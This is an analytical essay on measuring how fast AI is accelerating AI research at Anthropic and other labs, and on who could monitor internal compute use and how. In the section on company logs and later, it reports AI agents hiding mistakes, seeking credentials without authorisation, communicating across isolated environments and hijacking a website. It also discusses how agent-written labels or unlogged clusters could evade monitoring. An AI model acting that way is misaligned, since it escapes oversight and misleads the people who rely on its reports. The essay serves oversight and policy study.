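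Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can easily check the answer. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range reflects the team's judgement, not a statistical calculation, although Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a confidence interval in the newsletter commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

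METR calculated a confidence interval for one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster and so could not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but warned that this number was very uncertain. On the simplest reading, the extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and AI accounts for 0.72 of that 0.9. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old level. Greenblatt's formula gives the same figure for Kwa's estimate of researcher output. The match is not strong support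 for either estimate, because the exponents in the formula are guesses and Kwa was looking at code from several months earlier.

In informal Slack polls and interviews in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months before with Claude Mythos 5. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the output would make R&D 3.9 times as fast, well above the top of METR's range. According to Infobae, METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

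Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking most of METR's reasoning, though METR could disclose how far its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details about what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would also help other companies go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

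METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on its cooperation. METR did contradict Anthropic's public account, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. It compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may have welcomed a finding that its research was speeding up.

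### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. When it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor its own AI development closely. For most of 2026, it maintained that it had not reached it.

In April, when Anthropic described Mythos Preview, it said the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In August, it reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in late September, in its documentation for Opus 5.5. The estimate in its Haiku 5.5 documentation was 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than 1.7 because METR also counted new models that Anthropic had not released.

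These estimates disagree less than they seem to. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it used Anthropic's private numbers to check the August claim. That is literally "less than a factor of 2", but a measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. The answer also depends on whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold pace, the AI part is still below two. Anthropic has since declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models. Rodriguez notes that it has not said what it will do, only that it is evaluating the implications.

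METR had earlier criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The report relied substantially on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence was not public. In its original review, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It asked Anthropic to report "more leading indicators of AI progress", and internal compute could be one.

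### Reading the test scores

Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection to METR's result comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. With that jump counted separately, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose the scores used to rise by one point a month and have risen by 22.8 points in the year since October 2025. On METR's reading, the pace is now 1.9 points a month. On Ord's, it is 1.4 points a month, which accounts for 16.8 points, and the larger run added the other 6. Over the next six months, the scores would rise by 11.4 points at METR's pace and 8.4 at Ord's, a difference equal to three months of progress at the old rate.

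Test scores may be too imprecise to show quickly whether compute surges come before faster progress. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Another Epoch AI table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130. The best scores rose by about 17 points a year between the two releases, so the interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone spans nearly five months of progress. Averaging over several new models would reduce the error, but a company releases only a few strong models a year.

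METR's finding that training compute was not growing faster only partly answers Ord. Training compute can stay on the same long-run trend but grow unevenly, with one huge run following several modest ones, and a comparison that starts just before the huge run will overstate the pace. METR gave a better answer by repeating the analysis with different statistical methods and sets of tests, and without certain models. Almost every version still gave a pace of about two.

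The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord differently, arguing that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the published test scores. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That may well be true, but outsiders can trust it only as far as they trust METR's judgement. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

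Other findings make Anthropic's doubling less remarkable. The company's speed-up is smaller when measured against its competitors instead of its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up, in which case its pace should slow once it has done so. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

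Reinforcement learning is another possible cause of recent fast progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, attributes that progress largely to a shift of compute towards this kind of training. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 30% can do 30 times as much of it without adding any compute. It cannot repeat this increase, so afterwards reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. The forecast was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR, which saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

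The assessment has changed some people's minds, including Greenblatt's. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now thinks he was seriously wrong. But METR's result does not settle whether research can keep accelerating by itself. A company whose agents permanently double its pace progresses faster, but at a steady rate, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated in July that the feedback was still too weak to sustain acceleration. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months, but a single doubling does not show that such a sequence will follow.

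### Which rose first

The table shows Anthropic's agent use alongside the progress of its models. The code figures come from Kwa, and the training dates of the unreleased models come from The Indian Express.

| Period | Agent use | Progress and models |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | Code per contributor at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level | Test scores start rising about twice as fast, in October |
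| January–March 2026 | Code at 5.8 times; internal use of Claude begins a 250-fold rise in value; Claude leads under 1% of AI R&D in February | Staff have Mythos Preview |
| April–June 2026 | Code at 8 times; value of internal use passes monthly staff costs in April | Anthropic describes Mythos Preview and puts the acceleration "well short of" a doubling |
| July–October 2026 | Claude leads 26% of AI R&D in August | Anthropic finishes training three unreleased models |

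Going by these dates, the surge in internal use came after scores began rising faster. Scores sped up in October 2025, and the 250-fold rise in internal use dates from January. Internal use may have been growing before January, but the figures in Anthropic's filing do not go back that far.

The gap is probably larger than the dates suggest. A model's score depends on research the company did before it finished training the model, often months earlier. Scores that turned upwards in October 2025 must partly reflect work from the summer, when Anthropic's agents were weaker and staff used them less. This fits METR's conclusion that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

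Cause and effect also run in both directions. The speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Better models make agents worth using, so agent use should rise after each improvement, and the extra use may then help produce the next one. Progress could therefore appear to come before or after a rise in agent use, depending on which part of this loop is observed.

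Regular reports of internal compute use could have given an earlier warning than any public evidence, showing something unusual about six months before METR published, although an observer would not have known whether the extra compute was speeding up research. If internal use doubled about once a month from January, it was already up eightfold by April. That spring, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged from public data that it was too early to tell. By November there were more models to test, but Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public ones could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

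The dates of progress are also uncertain by a few months. Kwa places Mythos Preview inside Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, but the public documentation is from April. Dating progress by public release makes agent use seem to come earlier, relative to progress, than it did. Dating progress by the end of training removes much of this error, but outsiders usually learn that date late or never.

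### How far agent compute lags

Chan and colleagues expect many measures of automation to lag, and Anthropic's ratings of who leads the work did. In February Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI R&D, although its test scores had been rising faster for four months. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which a measure of AI-led work leaves out. METR had made a similar point in its review of Anthropic's February report, saying the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Agent compute includes the compute used to assist people, so it should lag less.

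Their other objection concerns the last task people still do. Suppose a research project has ten steps, done one after another, that each take a person ten hours, and an agent does a step 50 times as fast.

| Steps done by agents | Hours per project | Pace of research | Agent-hours in every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 51 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 9 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

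When agents take over the last of the ten steps, the share of steps they do rises only from 90% to 100%, but research goes nearly six times as fast. An alarm based on the share of tasks would barely register the change. A record of agent compute would show it, because agents no longer have to wait for a person and so run about 6.6 times as many hours. The objection is therefore weaker for agent compute than for the share of tasks.

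The example leaves out experiments, which can't be rushed, and assumes spare chips. If the last human step is choosing what to investigate, and agents and experiments already fill every research chip, better choices make each experiment more valuable without increasing chip use. Progress could then accelerate sharply with no change in agent compute. OpenAI's researchers may already be close to that position, since they would rather give up much of their team's headcount than the same share of its compute.

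Even when agent compute rises, it rises at the same time as the pace of research. It gives early warning only of higher test scores, because the company still has to train a model with the new discoveries and test it. That delay may be a few months, and it shrinks as companies train new models more often. Anthropic finished three models between July and October.

### What one company can prove

One acceleration at one company provides almost no statistical evidence about whether agent use rises before progress speeds up. If both orders were equally likely, agent use would rise first half the time. It would have to rise first at five out of five companies before chance became an unlikely explanation, with a probability of 1 in 32. That figure assumes the companies are independent, but real companies buy similar chips, copy each other's methods and adopt coding agents at about the same time.

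Comparing monthly figures within a company doesn't show whether surges in agent use come before faster progress. Agent use and test scores have both risen almost continuously, and any two rising series look closely related. A useful comparison would check whether unusually fast growth in agent use came before unusually fast progress, but a year of data contains few months of either.

Adding companies' figures together can create an acceleration that none of the companies had. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total's growth sped up because Anthropic had become a larger part of it.

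Estimating how often the signal gives false alarms requires examples of companies where agent use surged but progress did not speed up. OpenAI is an obvious candidate for a second test. Its agent use has risen enormously, but METR assessed acceleration only at Anthropic, and no outside group has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI.

OpenAI has published one data series that could help. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the company released figures in November on how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A company can measure it whenever it trains a model, even one it never releases, which makes it easier to tell when progress sped up or slowed down. But perplexity covers only pre-training, so if agents mostly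 speed up reinforcement learning, it could improve at its usual rate while the models get better much faster.

Companies could run a stronger test internally, because their teams adopt agents at different times. For example, the pre-training team might start using a new agent in March and the reinforcement-learning team in June. If each team's results improve faster a few months after it starts, and not before, agents are a more likely cause than a new data centre that serves both teams. The company would have to record the dates and the expected delay in advance, so that nobody could pick a delay afterwards to fit the results. The teams that adopt agents first may already be the ones improving fastest, so managers could choose the order at random.

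## Choosing who collects the data

Comparing teams that adopt agents at different times requires records of individual compute jobs, and only the company has them. It also has the most to gain or lose from what they show. Other possible collectors know less, so the practical problem is finding people who can check the company's figures against evidence it doesn't control.

### The company's own logs

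Engineers at an AI company share its chips by submitting jobs to a scheduler, a program that keeps a queue and assigns chips as they come free. The scheduler logs who submitted each job, which chips ran it and for how long. For very large jobs, the company reserves chips weeks or months ahead, and these reservations are the only records made before the compute is used. If managers reserved a block of chips for research agents from January, someone who saw the reservation in November would know about the surge before it began, provided the plan held.

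The scheduler's log is less useful for tracking agents, because an agent doesn't usually get chips of its own. It sends requests to a model that is already running, and the scheduler records only one long job, such as a model occupying 5,000 chips. To find out who used that model, the company needs the model's request log, which links each request to an account. The company can then divide the chips' time among the accounts, but it can't tell from an account what a request was for.

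Chan and colleagues propose two classifiers for this, one for jobs and one for agent logs. Anthropic already sorts sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, into nine "work modes", such as building something new, fixing something broken, or directing other agents. Each session gets the one mode that best describes its purpose.

A warning system would also need to label each session's project, because "fixing something broken" could mean repairing the code that trains the next model or repairing a billing page. Long sessions need more than one activity label. If a researcher spends an hour planning and then leaves eight agents running overnight, a classifier that labels the whole session "planning" assigns the agents' overnight compute to the wrong activity.

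Classifier errors can hide a surge or create the appearance of one. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of research agents' inference but also labels 5% of all other inference as research. If the agents' true share of inference is 10%, the classifier reports 13.5%. If their share doubles to 20%, it reports 22%, so the doubling looks like a rise of about 60%. A company that has measured these error rates by checking a sample by hand can recover the true share by subtracting 5% from the reported share and dividing by 0.85.

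The correction stops working when the error rates change. Suppose the finance department starts writing its own software, and the classifier begins labeling 10% of other inference as research. If the agents' true share is still 10%, the classifier gives 18%, and the old correction reduces that to about 15%. The company would report a 50% rise in the agents' share when the share had not changed. To avoid this, it has to repeat the hand check every time it reports.

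Agents also submit jobs and may fill in the labels themselves. Those labels need as much checking as labels written by a manager with a target to meet. In September, according to Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, including hiding mistakes, seeking credentials without authorisation and communicating between environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

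Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because it reveals how a company's resources and research productivity compare with its rivals'. Many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. A company might also shade its figures differently for different audiences, since it may want regulators to think it has automated little and investors to think it has automated a lot.

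A company can also mislead without reporting anything false. The risk report that Anthropic published in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

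Some events reach the public late or never. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials kept this quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the attack on Hugging Face. A company that can stay silent about such an incident can easily stay silent about a change in how it allocates its chips.

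### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that he committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. The evaluators would be embedded in the company, with roughly the access of an employee. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Amodei wanted them to be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same".

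In a paper published the same month, Chan, Jack Clark, Jakub Pachocki, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others also called for embedded auditors. Clark co-founded Anthropic and Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so the idea has senior support inside the companies the auditors would examine.

The plan included compute from early on. When Anthropic published its figures on agents and compute allocation that month, it said it would embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor such metrics.

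The first evaluators have since started work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

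No other evaluator has that much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access, which would give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval. It has also talked to Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator.

OpenAI was further behind. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's matching step as a promise, though OpenAI had by then signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, as had Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

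METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed is separate from the embedded scheme. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the study began well before the scheme. The study is still the best available evidence of what outsiders can learn this way. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR examined data on training compute and staffing, saw employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, which would have provided data close to what a compute warning needs.

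The ban on seeing model architecture matters less if evaluators can read the scheduler's log, because they can then count chip-hours directly. With only token counts, they would need to know how much compute each token used, which depends on the model's design.

Six people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that anyone with employee-level access will have as much to read as an employee does, so the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up. He has seen auditors of large systems make real discoveries in the areas they had time for and miss the rest.

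This objection is strong for an audit of a whole company but much weaker for a single number such as the agents' share of compute, which evaluators can estimate from a random sample. Suppose they pick 1,000 chip-hours at random from the logs and check what the chips were doing in each. If 150 were spent running research agents, the estimated share is 15%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. At ten minutes per chip-hour, the checking would take one person about a month. Samples of this size would clearly show a rise from 5% to 15%.

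However, random sampling can't reveal chips missing from the logs. If a company runs its most sensitive agents on a cluster with its own scheduler and doesn't tell the evaluators, the sample will give a precise estimate that leaves out that cluster. Evaluators need a chip total from another source to compare with the logs.

The evaluators may also know the answer but be unable to publish it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic counts compute and training data among the information too commercially sensitive to share with the public. METR found in its study that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. A good compromise might be for the company to agree in advance that the evaluators can publish one coarse statement, such as whether the agents' share of compute has doubled since the last report. Rivals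 would learn little from it about the size of the company's fleet.

Evaluators could have their own reasons to stay quiet. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The companies also choose their reviewers, so an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing risks losing the next invitation, and rival evaluators will notice. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports some protections: evaluators may not hold a stake in the company or depend on it financially, and even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR has asked for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about the limits on access.

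Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

### Cloud providers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These companies bill for the hardware, so they know how many chips of each type a customer has and for how long. They can also measure the power that the chips draw and the traffic between them. They have this information within hours, and it doesn't depend on how the AI company labels its computing use.

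The bill gives the evaluators the independent total they need. Suppose a company's logs account for 88 of every 100 chip-hours that its providers billed, and research agents used 15 of those 88. The missing 12 may have been idle or used by unrecorded agents, so the agents' true share of the billed compute lies between 15% and 27%. The evaluators could narrow that range by asking about the missing 12, which they wouldn't know about without the bill.

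Providers might also be able to distinguish training from inference without reading any customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one calculation and must exchange results at every step before any can continue. They therefore send each other a lot of data, and their power use fluctuates in sync. They also run near full load for weeks. When a model serves customers, small groups of chips handle separate requests, so there is little traffic between groups, and the load rises and falls with the working day.

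These differences are clear only at the extremes. During reinforcement learning, the chips that run practice attempts behave like chips serving customers until the model updates. A small experiment may need only one server, so there would be no traffic between servers to observe. A company that wanted to hide a training run could also change the patterns, for example by giving chips pointless work to keep their power use steady, although this would use up some of its compute.

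Even a perfect test for training would miss the quantity that matters most here, the compute used by research agents. Agents and customers' chatbots both run inference, and they may share the same copy of a model. Suppose customers need 10,000 chips by day but only 4,000 at night, when the company gives the other 6,000 to its agents. The provider sees 10,000 busy chips around the clock. It might guess that customers don't account for all the use at night, but safety monitoring or data generation would produce the same pattern.

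Several providers would have to pool their records to measure a company's total compute use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic signed large expansions with Amazon and Google in April, added CoreWeave and agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. If Anthropic moved its agents from Amazon's chips to Google's, Amazon would see a sharp drop in use and Google a surge.

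Providers also run some inference that the AI companies don't control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and Epoch AI thinks counting this could add around 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's compute. Counting it would also change the ratio of internal to external inference. Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute, with 50 serving customers and 10 running internal agents. The ratio of agent use to customer use is 20%. If Microsoft's 25 units count as customer use, the ratio falls to 13%. A company could therefore lower its ratio just by starting to count inference that its partners were already running.

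Google supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it through Google DeepMind. xAI also competes with Anthropic while renting it computing capacity. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to object if either company analysed the power use of the chips Anthropic uses to work out what it was researching. Providers also have little reason to volunteer such reports, since a customer that spends billions of dollars a year can switch to another provider.

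Companies that own their data centres escape this check. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies, so the provider and the customer answer to the same management. xAI, now part of SpaceX, mostly runs on its own data centres in Memphis. A rule that relied on cloud providers would therefore cover OpenAI and Anthropic well but several of their main competitors poorly, and it would give companies that rent data centres a reason to build their own.

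### Estimates from outside

Even researchers with no access can estimate how much compute a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five companies, using their disclosed power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. The table gives its estimates for the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Company | Central estimate | 90% interval | Whose chips |
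|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

SpaceXAI, whose compute is mostly in two well-studied data centres, has the narrowest interval. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest is split between DeepMind and uses such as recommending content. Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

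OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years in units of power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power rose about 9.5-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity rose about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. An observer who tracked only electricity would therefore miss almost half of the increase in computing capacity.

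Satellite photographs can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power connections while it is still under construction. Few other sources are available this early, but the photographs show a site's capacity, not how it is used. They are most useful for checking whether a surge in internal compute use coincided with the opening of a large new site.

Outsiders can see little of how a company divides its compute. Epoch AI estimates from reported spending that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference for its products in 2025, and that R&D's share was higher in 2024. Suppose OpenAI had doubled its agents' share in 2025 from 5% to 10% of all its compute. The increase would be about 87,000 H100 equivalents, less than a tenth of the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for the total. If the chips came from experiments, the split between R&D and products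 wouldn't change either.

Some of the inputs also come from interested parties. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, over 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have bought much of its capacity late in the year, which would reconcile the two figures. Even so, any estimate based on the memo depends on how accurate OpenAI's information about its rival was.

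Financial filings are more credible, because a company that lies to investors in a filing faces legal penalties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that Anthropic has filed its listing documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These contain the 250-fold rise in internal use, a number that no outside estimator could have produced. But companies choose most of the operating figures they include, and may drop one that becomes unflattering. Google's and Meta's accounts combine their AI laboratories with much larger businesses. Filings also report on months that have already ended.

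Anthropic wrote in its essay on AI building itself that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can.

### Governments and staff

Only a government could require a company, its cloud providers and its electricity suppliers to report separately, and then compare their reports. The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend might cover only industry totals.

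Industry totals protect companies' secrets but hide surges at individual companies. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 5% of their compute on research agents, and one of them triples its share to 15%. The industry figure rises only from 5% to 7%. The government therefore needs each company's own figure, even if it publishes only the total. If just two companies report, publishing the total lets each subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

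Collecting this data also takes people who understand it. An official reading a table of chip-hours by purpose must know that practice attempts can appear under inference, that a new classifier can create a jump, and that an abandoned model can look like a burst of experiments. Governments compete with the companies to hire these people. They also have to keep the data safe, because the leading companies' compute allocations would be valuable to foreign spies and to anyone trading the companies' shares.

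Political will may be the larger obstacle in the United States, where the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, which would make the arrangement depend less on goodwill. Until a law exists, most of what a government knows will be what companies choose to share.

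Employees can report what official channels leave out. A researcher may notice that her experiments wait longer in the queue because agents are using the chips. An engineer who maintains the scheduler may know about a cluster that isn't in the logs, or about an instruction to classify agent work as monitoring. One such report could expose a deception that a careful audit of the logs would miss.

Staff are a poor source of regular measurements, though. Few people see allocations for the whole company, and staff tend to report only when they are worried. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning drew attention to the danger but gave outsiders no figure to track. Confidentiality agreements discourage more specific reports, as does the prospect of valuable shares when a company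 is about to go public. Staff risk less by speaking privately to an embedded evaluator, because they don't have to resign or go to the press.

The table assumes that each collector has the access described above and that the company cooperates with the evaluators.

| Collector | Total compute | Training versus inference | Internal agent compute | Experiment compute | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
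| The company | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it labels requests by purpose | Yes, if it labels jobs by purpose | Within days; reservations come earlier |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if the logs match the bills | Yes | Yes, from a random sample | Yes, from a random sample | Weeks, though they may be unable to publish the figures |
| Cloud providers | Only the part they rent out | Roughly, from power and network patterns | No | Large runs at most | Within hours |
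| Outside estimators | Roughly | Only through reported spending | No, unless the company discloses it | No, unless the company discloses it | Months; new buildings are visible earlier |
| Governments | Yes, with the power to require it | Yes, with the power to require it | Yes, if the company's labels are sound | Yes, if the company's labels are sound | Depends on the reporting schedule |
| Staff who report concerns | Rarely | Their own team's | Their own team's | Their own team's | Unpredictable |

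## Writing a disclosure rule for internal compute

With the right law, a government could collect every figure needed for a compute warning. Laws on the internal use of AI models in California, New York and the European Union mostly call for descriptions of risk instead. A company could triple the share of its chips that run research agents and still comply with all these laws.

### What the existing rules would reveal

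California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using those models internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly the same text. Both laws require developers to report on the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Each company must follow its own plan but decides how much to commit to in it.

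A surge could also fall outside what these reports cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Faster research doesn't meet this definition, so a company whose agents' share of compute had risen from 5% to 15% could honestly report that it had assessed catastrophic risk and found it low.

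Quarterly reports are also slow. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. A report on January to March that arrived in mid-April would have disclosed this internal use to the state about a week after the announcement.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify whether internal use counts. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the sources of risk that signatories must assess. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models, but they don't have to give numbers. A company could truthfully write that its researchers use the model to write code and run experiments whether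 agents used 1% of its chips or 30%.

An auditor under Illinois's SB 315 can compare a company's conduct with its commitments, but has nothing to compare on compute allocation if those commitments don't mention it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law.

The closest precedent for reporting compute itself is President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, and about the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit format, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Officials would have learned that a company had opened a huge data centre, but not whether its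 chips were running chatbots or research agents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a proposed rule for quarterly reports had taken effect. Congress could make a new requirement harder to cancel by putting it in a statute.

### What the proposals disagree about

In September OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and it repeated the call in November. Without such a law, companies choose what to publish. For example, according to OpenAI's November report, its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at customer prices in October, 62% more than in September. This shows that use is growing fast, but nobody can calculate from it what share of OpenAI's chips the agents use. If a law let companies choose the indicators, they could satisfy it with figures like this one.

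Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect confidential reports on the distribution of compute and the capital share. They also suggest reporting how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. This additional information would help officials interpret a surge. For example, a doubling in the number of agents is less worrying if they are fixing crashed programs than if they are deciding which safety tests a model has to pass.

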